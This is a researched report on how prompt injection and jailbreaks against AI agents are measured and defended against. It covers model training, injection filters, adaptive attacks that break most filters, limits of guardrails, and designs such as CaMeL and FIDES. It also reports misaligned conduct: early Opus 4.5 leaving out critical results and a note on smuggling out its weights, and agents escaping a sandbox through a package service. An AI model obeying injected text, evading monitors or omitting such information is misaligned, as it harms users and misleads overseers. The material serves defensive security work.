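| Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.03% (23) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) | 0.31% (7) | 0.45% (8) |
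| Computer use: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.14% (7) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) | 2.25% (4) | 0.82% (4) |
| Browsing: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% (81) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) | 0.93% (9) | 29.7% (71) |

Without any filters, attack success fell by a factor of 8 to 13 from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so the improvement came from the model itself. The coding result needs some caution because Anthropic used an attacker that had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models, and one that had practised on Opus 5 might have done better. In the computer-use test, by contrast, Shade optimised its attacks directly on the test cases.

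The successes were again concentrated in a few scenarios. In computer use, Opus 5's 0.54% attack success rate corresponds to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the fourteen scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. If the attempts had been independent and the scenarios equally difficult, the attacker would have succeeded in about nine of them. The average understates the risk for a company whose use resembles the weak scenario.

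Opus 5 and its filters together had no failures in the 129 browsing scenarios, but the model alone failed in 11. Anthropic calls the combined configuration auto mode. It includes probes, which flag suspicious text in tool results before the model acts on them, and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder reported the combined result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which credits only the model. The sample is also small. Even if the scenarios were typical of real attacks, a system with a true failure rate of 1% or 2% could easily have no failures in 129 scenarios.

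Anthropic also compared its models with competitors' models on a newer benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. It has 28 scenarios and a fixed set of 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable GPT-5.6 model. Muse Spark had the lowest rate of any non-Anthropic model, at 16.5%. With a single attempt, the attacker's chance was 0.2% against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

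Anthropic tested its own models without add-on filters and the others through their public services, which may have had filters running. Any such filters would have helped the competitors, so they can't explain Opus 5's lead. But Anthropic published the comparison itself, and its models may have become particularly good at resisting Gray Swan's style of attack because it has worked with those attacks for several releases. The comparison is also unfair to Google, because participants in the competition that supplied the attacks had targeted Gemini 3.1 Pro directly, so the set probably contains more attacks that work on it.

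Buyers have few other numbers for comparing developers. In early 2026, VentureBeat reported on Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 and described the company as the only AI developer that published numbers for prompt injection.

Newer models appear to continue the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported, but also found it more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick, repetitive work. Cheap models matter because companies may use them to read large volumes of untrusted text.

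### The case for training

Resistance trained into the model works in every deployment, even if the customer has installed no filter and written no policy, or is a small developer who has never heard of prompt injection. It also needs no extra component when the agent runs. It is therefore the easiest defence against injection to deliver by default.

A trained model can also judge what a piece of text means, which a fixed rule often can't. Suppose a user asks an agent to install a program by following its manual, which a third party wrote. The agent must follow most of the manual's instructions but ignore a line that tells it to upload the user's passwords. A rule that rejected every outside instruction would make the task impossible, but a good model can recognise that uploading passwords has nothing to do with installing the program.

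Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that some security decisions will always need a model because the right answer depends on context. When an agent is debugging software, for example, nobody can list in advance every file it will have to read, change or run, so someone or something must decide during the task whether a new step is reasonable.

They propose, though, that the model make that decision after seeing only a small, structured input, such as a proposed change to the agent's plan, rather than whatever an attacker has written. The model would answer one narrow question about that input, so developers would have to make it robust on one well-defined task instead of on every possible text. Training for this would be easier, and an attacker would have much less room to influence the answer.

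Models that better resist attack also make other defences more effective. If an injection succeeds once in 500 attempts instead of once in 20, an attacker needs many more tries to reach the next safeguard, and a monitor has more chances to detect the attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted but accepts that a robust model can reduce the burden on the rest of the system.

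### The case against relying on it

No developer can guarantee that a model will resist the next injection. OpenAI has said that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted by Narisetty and colleagues; The Decoder dates the statement to December 2025). OpenAI has a commercial interest in people trusting its agents, which makes this admission somewhat more credible.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a historical reason to agree. Researchers spent years trying to make image-recognition models robust to deliberately altered pictures, but attackers repeatedly found ways around their defences. The paper describes the same pattern in language models, where attackers keep succeeding without a substantial increase in effort. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data.

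The latest results weaken part of this argument. Attackers using the same tools succeed much less often than they did against models released only months earlier, so a successful attack must now take more effort, at least against the best models. The conjecture about persistent attackers is harder to dismiss. In the coding test, Opus 5 resisted more than 99% of attempts but still failed at least once in about a third of the scenarios. Narisetty and colleagues say that such a defence reduces incidents but doesn't bound them. Someone whose bank account could be emptied by one mistake needs to know the worst case as well as the average.

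Resistance to attack also varies in ways a customer would struggle to predict. Mythos 5, from Anthropic's most capable line of models, was among the most robust in coding but failed in more than half of the browsing scenarios. Sonnet 5 did far better in browsing. Extended thinking cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browsing. VentureBeat reports a similar contrast for Opus 4.6. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but in a graphical interface a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

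A customer therefore can't assume that a model that scores well in one product will be safe in another, or that a newer model will be safer at a particular job. Scores from different system cards are also hard to compare, because the attacks change. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted every attack in Anthropic's 2025 computer-use test, so the company planned stronger ones. Opus 4.6's poor result could reflect a weaker model, stronger attacks or both.

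Training can also change behaviour that it wasn't supposed to affect. In simulated tests of early versions of Opus 4.5, Anthropic found two cases where the model left important information out of its answers. In one, it misreported fictional search results that were critical of Anthropic's safety work. In the other, it failed to mention a fictional note, apparently from an earlier copy of the model, about how to smuggle out the model's parameters. Anthropic believes the best explanation is a side effect of its measures against prompt injection. A model that has learned to disregard suspicious text may also fail to tell the user about it. Anthropic found no wider tendency to mislead people about such topics.

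Some decisions would remain difficult even for a model that never confused data with instructions. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that finds online advice to install a package. The package seems relevant to the user's problem, but an attacker has tampered with it. Following the advice may be what the user wants, and people often follow such advice without checking it. Xiang and colleagues argue that no model, however good, can resolve such ambiguity alone, and that it may take a person's judgement or an organisation's policy on which packages the agent is allowed to install.

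## How well do filters placed around a model work?

A company that buys an AI product usually can't retrain the model but can put filters around it. Filters stop many known attacks, often at little cost. Most filters built to catch prompt injections have failed when attackers could keep adjusting their text. The best filters against jailbreaks have done much better, although they cover a narrow range of content.

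### One email's path through the filters

Suppose a user asks an AI office assistant to summarise the day's email. One message looks like a supplier's invoice but contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the salary records to an outside address.

The user's request first reaches an *input classifier*, a model trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. The classifier gives the request a score. The surrounding program blocks the request if the score exceeds a chosen threshold and otherwise lets it through, as it would a request for a summary.

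The assistant then fetches the email, and an injection detector can check it before the main model reads it. Many detectors are small language models fine-tuned on harmless text and known attacks. A *model-based judge* is a general-purpose model that receives the email with written instructions to look for an injection. It costs more to run, but it can take the user's request into account. For example, a user who asks for a summary has given no reason to send salary records anywhere.

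If the email passes, the main model may obey it and output a call to the email tool. A *gateway* is a program that carries all traffic between the assistant and its tools, so it can hold the call while another classifier or judge examines it. It can also enforce fixed rules, such as a ban on sending attachments outside the company.

Finally, an *output classifier* checks the assistant's answer to the user. A streaming classifier scores the answer as the model generates it and can cut it off partway through. Here the check comes too late, because the tool has already sent the salary records. In *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak defences on agents built from two small open models. They found that a defence could suppress the unsafe final answer even though the agent's planning, memory or tool use had already become unsafe. A low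 attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe if the tester looked only at its final answers.

### A thousand alerts for ten attacks

Attacks are rare in most companies' email, which makes even an accurate filter produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's assistants read 100,000 emails, of which 10 are malicious. The filter detects 95% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

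```
real attacks flagged = 0.95 × 10     = 9.5
false alarms         = 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000
```

About 1,000 alerts therefore contain 9 or 10 real attacks. A filter that caught every attack would add only half an attack to that average. The false-alarm rate matters far more. For half of the alerts to be real attacks, the filter could flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless emails.

The harm from false alarms depends on how flagged emails are handled. If a person spends two minutes on each alert, the company pays for about 34 hours of work to find the ten attacks, and someone who has dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss a real one. If the filter blocks flagged emails automatically, the assistants miss a thousand harmless messages. False alarms also become more likely as an agent reads more documents within a task. An agent that reads 20 has an 18% chance of at least one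 false alarm (1 − 0.99^20), if the errors are independent.

A company can raise a filter's threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the filter will then miss more attacks. The company needs a better filter to reduce both at once.

### PromptArmor

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best published results for an injection filter. The filter asks an ordinary commercial model whether a piece of text contains an injection and, if it does, has the model copy out the injected words. Simple code finds those words in the original, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. The agent then continues with the remaining text, so a detected attack doesn't have to stop the user's task.

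Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and four standard ways of wording an injection. Without a defence, at least one of the four wordings worked in 54.5% of cases. When GPT-4.1 also acted as the judge, none of them ever worked. The agent also completed 72.0% of its users' tasks, up from 64.3%, because attacks no longer diverted it.

So the same model obeyed many injections as an agent but missed only 0.13% of them as a judge. Detecting an injection seems much easier for a model when that is its only task. But the judge needs to be capable. GPT-3.5 missed 15.7% of injections and wrongly flagged 11.2% of harmless texts, even with a definition of prompt injection added to its instructions. An open model with only 0.6 billion parameters wrongly flagged 62.6% of harmless texts.

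PromptArmor's false-alarm rate was 0.07% with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.56% with GPT-4.1. In the example of 100,000 emails, either version would catch practically all ten attacks, but GPT-4o would raise about 70 false alarms and GPT-4.1 about 560. A small detector from the security company Protect AI, which Shi and colleagues tested for comparison, would catch eight attacks and raise about 28,400 false alarms. All three could do worse on ordinary email, which is more varied than a benchmark and often contains instructions for its recipient.

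Shi and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which a program called AgentVigil repeatedly altered attack templates and kept those that worked. The five best templates it found against the agent protected by PromptArmor succeeded only 0.34% of the time. But they were also less effective against an unprotected agent, succeeding 37.0% of the time, compared with 70.5% for templates that AgentVigil had developed without PromptArmor present. The search may have made its attacks less conspicuous by making them less effective. A more capable attacker might find text that is both inconspicuous and effective.

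### Attackers who respond to the filter

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences against much stronger attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Only four are stand-alone filters. The others add instructions to the model's prompt, train the model, or run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

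| Type of defence | Defences tested | Earlier results | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | As low as 1% for the first two, with fixed attacks | Over 95% for each |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 0–28%, with a fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71–94% on the same model |
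| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Near-zero misses for Data Sentinel | Over 80% and 95% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure where they could. RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks, and the rest target injections.

Hidden checks are the most inventive of the four types. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, something in the data must have prompted them. An automated search for attacks still got past MELON in 76% of cases without knowing how MELON worked, and in 95% when it knew.

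Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. In some tests the attacker could examine the model's parameters, and in others it could only submit text and observe the result. All their attacks repeat a loop of proposing text, scoring how close it came to working, and using the best attempts to write the next ones. Depending on the test, the proposals came from a gradient method, a model trained by reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, or people, more than 500 of whom took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

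The search attack produced these results for the four filters on AgentDojo:

| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro: utility | Fixed attack | Search attack | GPT-5 Mini: utility | Fixed attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 77% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 61% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 42% | 0% | 81% |
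| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 54% | 0% | 49% |

PIGuard gave the most protection but reduced Gemini's utility by almost half. PromptGuard blocked few attacks and reduced utility only slightly. Nasr and colleagues left out some attack goals when they tested Protect AI's detector, which may be why the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini was higher with the detector than with no filter. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a filter, so a tester who used only that attack would have thought the unfiltered model was secure.

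A search success rate of 90% means that in 90% of the scenarios, the search found at least one injection that got through within 800 tries. Where it succeeded against Gemini, it typically needed 13 tries with no filter, between 21 and 30 with three of the filters, and 46 with PIGuard. The attacker therefore needed roughly two to four times as many tries with a filter as without one. Of 29 scenarios that both the search and human contestants attempted, the search beat 69% and the contestants together beat all of them.

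Nasr and colleagues explain that many successful injections contain nothing obviously harmful and don't openly contradict the user. They resemble the notes and procedures in ordinary office documents, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of harmless text.

The test was harsher than most real attacks because the search received each filter's confidence score after every try, which a company wouldn't reveal to an outsider. That difference matters less for a detector that anyone can download, such as PromptGuard, because an attacker can practise against a private copy. The result also depends heavily on the model behind the filter. For example, AutoDojo's generated attacks rarely succeeded when PIGuard protected DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

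Nasr and colleagues say they aimed to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. They didn't test PromptArmor, so their results don't show whether it would have failed like the smaller detectors or kept its 0.34%.

### Filters against jailbreaks

Anthropic has developed a series of filters to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Its developers wrote a "constitution" describing which content to forbid and allow, and used it to generate training examples. An output classifier checked answers for harmful content as the model generated them, while an input classifier blocked harmful requests and attempts to get around the output classifier.

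*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that later testing revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request in harmless-looking pieces through a long text, or get the model to give a disguised answer that looked innocent on its own. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run.

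The developers also reduced the computation needed by adding a lightweight classifier that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because the lightweight classifier doesn't refuse anything itself.

They then replaced it with a *linear probe*, which calculates a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations. The model has to compute those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, its scores are averages over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't make an exchange look harmful. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system uses a combination of the probe's and classifier's scores to decide whether to refuse.

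To test each version, Anthropic paid people to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight test questions about such weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was classed as a high-risk vulnerability.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Running cost relative to the previous generation | Live traffic refused |
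|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. In a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused one in 2,000 exchanges, or 0.05%. The first published version had refused 0.38%.

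The 3.5% figure is relative to the cost of the previous filters, not the cost of running the model. The first published version added 23% to the cost of running the model. If the previous generation in this comparison had a similar overhead, the final system would add a little under 1%.

The reduction in cost is better established than the improvement in robustness. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the two-stage system. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the exchange classifier's rate, the average would have been 1.8, so finding one is not unusual. The results also depend on who does the testing, because outside experts using automated tools and considerable effort found a universal jailbreak, while the paid testers found none.

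Attackers who get past such filters may also receive worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions using each of two disguises that attackers had used. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Why injections may be harder to filter

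A jailbreak filter can look for content such as instructions for making a nerve agent, which are dangerous whoever asks for them. Injections have no characteristic content. "Send the budget to this address" is a legitimate request if it comes from the user and an attack if a stranger wrote it in the meeting notes. A filter that checks only the words can't distinguish the two, and one that also checks the source must still determine whether the user would want the agent to act on the text.

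How well a filter works also depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs long, accurate answers to many questions, and has to get each answer past a classifier designed to detect that material. Disguising the answers tends to make them worse. An attacker who wants an agent to leak a file may need only one successful tool call, which can look the same as hundreds of legitimate ones.

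A jailbreaker talks to the model directly and can adjust the attack after seeing how it responds. This is an advantage over someone who plants an injection in an email, who may never learn what happened to it.

These reasons are plausible, but the published results can't show how much of the gap they explain. Anthropic trained its classifiers for one narrow subject, gave them access to the model's internal activations and improved them over several rounds of attack. Most of the injection filters that Nasr and colleagues broke were small models without those advantages. Opus 5 had no failures in the browsing test once Anthropic added its injection filters, which also use probes on the model's activations. A well-resourced injection filter may therefore do much better than the small ones, at least when it protects a model that already resists most attacks.

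### Stacking filters

Developers often respond to a weak filter by adding another. If each of two filters misses 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, an attack gets past both only 1% of the time. The failures may not be independent, though. Two filters trained on similar examples will tend to miss the same attacks. If each misses a share m and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

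```
both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)
```

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks (m = 10%), the share that gets past both is 1% when their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1, because the second filter then catches nothing that the first one missed.

False alarms also add up. If either filter can block a message and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, together they can flag up to 2%. A company could instead block only the messages that both filters flag. If the filters' errors were independent, this would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the pair would miss 19% of attacks instead of 1%.

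Combining filters that work differently helps. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts. A probe combined with a small external classifier did better than two external classifiers combined, even though the probe adds almost no compute. The scores of the two external classifiers were more closely correlated, which suggests they made more of the same mistakes.

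Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences against 19 jailbreak techniques. The defences included input filters, output filters and methods that rewrite the user's request. No single defence was best everywhere, but well-chosen combinations blocked many more attacks with little loss of utility. However, all the techniques already existed, and none was designed to defeat the combination it faced. Each was also limited to a fixed number of queries per harmful goal, between 5 and 80.

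A filter's miss rate on a fixed set of attacks does not predict how well it will stop an attacker who adapts. Suppose two filters together miss a random 1% of the attacker's variations. One attempt will probably fail, but with 800 attempts, the number Nasr and colleagues allowed their search, the chance of at least one success is 99.97% (1 − 0.99^800). If the first filter alone misses 10%, adding the second raises the average number of attempts needed from 10 to 100, which may deter a casual attacker or give the company time to notice. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined.

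### A proof that guardrails can always be defeated?

In June 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published the proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. The preprint is *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025).

The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent set of mathematical rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version about the lengths of computer programs. He takes a prompt x that the policy forbids, a number n, and the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits."

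The statement must be true for infinitely many prompts. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can make one longer by adding harmless words.

A program could search through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until a checker verifies, for one of the prompts, that no program shorter than n bits can output it. The program would then output that prompt. It needs only some fixed code and about log₂ n bits to store n, so for large n it is far shorter than n bits. It would therefore output the prompt even though the checker verified that no program that short can. This contradiction means the search can never succeed, so for large n the checker can't verify any statement of this kind, even though infinitely many are true.

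Vassilev's proof doesn't establish his conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, and a filter can block harmful prompts without proving anything about program length. Vassilev even defines the forbidden prompts in his proof as ones that the policy blocks. The theorem would still hold for a filter that rejected everything, which would be useless but which no prompt could get past. His conclusion may be right about real guardrails, but the experiments support it much better than the proof does.

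Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in the preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, establish a more relevant limit for filters on the outputs of a model that could produce any possible text. A perfect filter, which blocks everything forbidden and allows everything else, exists only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether a given text breaks it. They reason that a perfect filter would provide such an algorithm. One could run the model on every prompt in turn until it produced the text in question, then check whether the filter blocked it.

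No algorithm can predict, for every possible program, whether running it would delete files. A filter that blocks every program that would do so must therefore also block infinitely many harmless texts. This limit doesn't apply to a ban that an algorithm can always check, such as a ban on a list of phrases. Amer and colleagues stress that the limit doesn't determine how often a filter makes mistakes in ordinary use, where it could still be right almost every time. They also point out that a monitor which checks each action as a program runs can enforce the ban on deletion exactly, because it only has to recognise a deletion command when one arrives. They therefore favour controlling an agent's actions over judging its text in advance.

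Even a valid proof that a bypass exists wouldn't show how much effort it takes to find. Every encrypted message has a key that unlocks it, but guessing a 128-bit key would take about 10^38 attempts on average, so the key's existence isn't a practical concern. The effort needed to defeat a guardrail has to be measured, and the measurements vary enormously. When the search by Nasr and colleagues beat PIGuard, it typically took 46 attempts, whereas Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts on the final jailbreak filters and found one partial bypass.

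Vassilev accepts this point. He notes that his proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding exploits, and he told NIST that the aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails often, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

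## How can a product stay safe when its model is fooled?

Some attacks will get past both training and filters, so a maker also has to plan for a model that is already following an attacker's instructions. The product then needs ordinary program code, whose rules the attacker's wording can't change, to decide which of the model's actions take effect. Several research groups have built agents like this, which differ mainly in what the code checks before allowing an action.

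### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a product should prevent forbidden actions however its model behaves, whether an attacker controls the model, the model makes a mistake or it pursues a goal of its own. If the model attempts something forbidden and the product blocks it, security hasn't failed. The argument that the product is secure should also still hold if the model changes.

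Security then depends on the trusted core around the model, which the paper calls the *trusted computing base*. For an agent, it includes the operating system, the sandbox that isolates the agent, the written policy and the reference monitor. Keeping this core small gives an attacker fewer places to look for a bug. The core also has to withstand attacks from the model itself.

The paper takes five principles from older computer security. The assistant that sends Bob his document can illustrate them all.

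- **Least privilege.** For this request, the assistant needs to read the notes, fetch one document and send one email. It shouldn't be able to open the salary records while it does so.
- **Complete mediation.** The reference monitor must check every action, with no way around it. Checking the email tool achieves little if the assistant can also display images from the web. It could write the budget's figures into an image's address, and the attacker's server would receive them when the image loaded.
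- **Tamper resistance.** Suppose the monitor allows email only to people on a contact list, but the assistant can edit the list. An injection could make it add the attacker first and then send the email with the monitor's approval.
- **Secure information flow.** The assistant may read the budget and may send email, but it still shouldn't email the budget to a stranger. Separate permissions for reading and sending can't express that rule.
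- **Human weakness.** A user may approve a request without understanding it, an administrator may write a loose policy, and a programmer may leave a bug in the monitor. The design should allow for such mistakes.

Writing the policy is the hardest part. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. The permissions an agent needs change with each request and sometimes partway through a task. People also use words like "sensitive", which a monitor can't evaluate until someone turns them into conditions on particular files and addresses.

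A second language model could make these judgements directly, but the paper argues against using one as the monitor because nobody can specify exactly what it will allow. The paper instead proposes having software translate the user's wishes into formal rules, verifying the translation, and enforcing the rules with ordinary code. Reliable verification is still an unsolved problem, partly because the user's sentence may be ambiguous.

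Formal rules have some practical advantages. A company can find out why the monitor refused an action, and it can analyse the rules without waiting for an attack. It can also tighten them safely, because removing a permission never allows something that the old rules forbade, whereas a retrained model might allow something it used to refuse.

One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will escape any confinement. The paper replies that escapes so far have come from incomplete enforcement, as when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a shared package service that could access the internet on their behalf. The reply is probably right about that case but hard to test, because almost any escape would look like incomplete enforcement afterwards.

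### Bob's document in CaMeL

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed dividing an assistant between two models. A *privileged model* plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A *quarantined model* reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary code carries values between them, and the privileged model refers to those values by name without seeing them.

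In CaMeL, as TechSpot explains, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a stripped-down version of Python. For Bob's document, a simplified program might look like this:

```
notes    = read_file("notes from last meeting")
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title    = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = read_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
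```

The request then goes through these steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone. It doesn't know Bob's address or which document he wants.
2. An *interpreter*, the ordinary software that runs the program, opens the notes.
3. The interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model, which returns an address and a title.
4. The interpreter stores both values with a record that they came from the notes. It then fetches the document, and records where that came from too.
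5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the recipient and the attachment against the maker's policy. It can send the email, block it or ask the user.

Suppose the policy requires the assistant to get the user's consent before sending a document to anyone who doesn't already have permission to open it. If Bob is a colleague with access to the budget, the assistant can email it to him without asking the user.

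Now suppose the notes contain an attacker's instruction to forward the salary records. The plan was fixed in advance, so the instruction can't add a second email. The quarantined model may well obey the instruction, but it has no tools, so the worst it can do is return a wrong address or title.

The attacker does better by replacing Bob's address in the notes with their own. The quarantined model correctly reports the new address, so dividing the work between two models doesn't prevent the attack. The email tool's policy stops it because the attacker's address doesn't belong to anyone with permission to open the budget. The interpreter holds the email and shows the user where it was about to go. If the maker hadn't written that policy, the budget would have gone to the attacker.

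The same rule limits what the attacker can do by changing the document's title in the notes. If the notes now name the salary records, the assistant can send those records to Bob only if he already has access to them. But the attacker could still redirect the budget to another colleague who is allowed to open it.

The policy can't verify that an address is really Bob's. If Bob works for another firm, his real address and the attacker's both come from the notes, and neither belongs to anyone with access to the budget. The user has to choose, and may not remember Bob's address.

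*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by CaMeL's developers Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. This is a net loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended agent could do. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens, which makes it more expensive to run. Willison welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) as an exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

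### Labels on data in FIDES

Writing the whole program in advance is awkward when the next step depends on what the notes contain. FIDES, a design from Microsoft, keeps the usual cycle in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both FIDES and CaMeL as implementations of Willison's two-model pattern, because both keep untrusted data away from the planning model.

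In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) attach two labels to each piece of data. An *integrity* label records whether the data is trusted, and a *confidentiality* label records who may read it. Data derived from several sources carries the restrictions of all of them, so a summary of a trusted file and an untrusted one is untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text that draws on both.

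Nobody can reliably work out which parts of a model's input influenced its answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of the whole input. A single untrusted email would therefore make all the model's later decisions untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term *label explosion* for the general problem, in which everything ends up carrying every label and the labels become useless.

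FIDES prevents this by selectively hiding data from the model. When a tool returns something that would make the model's input less trusted, the surrounding code stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model might receive the date of an email, for example, but not its text. To get information about the text, it can send a question to a quarantined model, and the answer goes into another variable.

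Before each tool call, FIDES can enforce an integrity rule and a confidentiality rule:

- **Integrity:** a call with serious consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it.
- **Confidentiality:** a call that sends data may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

The confidentiality rule doesn't stop an injection from triggering an email, but it limits what the email can reveal. A maker can relax the integrity rule for particular arguments. For instance, the maker might require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source but allow its text to come from a web search.

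If outsiders can edit the meeting notes, the strict integrity rule blocks the email to Bob even when nobody has tampered with his address. NCC Group's way around this is to have the model choose from a contact list. FIDES labels data by type as well as by source, so its policy can allow a choice from the list but reject free text.

In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar event. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planning model reads the answer. The answer is untrusted, but a single yes or no can hardly contain an instruction, so the policy can let the planning model continue. A second query then extracts the details into a variable for the calendar tool, though an attacker could still create a bogus appointment.

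Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They did not use these restricted answers, which most of the benchmark's tasks don't need. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without an attack, and the number of injections that succeeded in a separate test with attacks. The average weights the four groups of tasks equally.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average | Successful injections |
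|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% | 152 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 61% | 21 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even with an ordinary agent. Hiding data without the checks let 21 injections through, because nothing stopped the planning model from opening an untrusted variable and carrying on. FIDES mainly helps by recovering some of the tasks the checks would otherwise block. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

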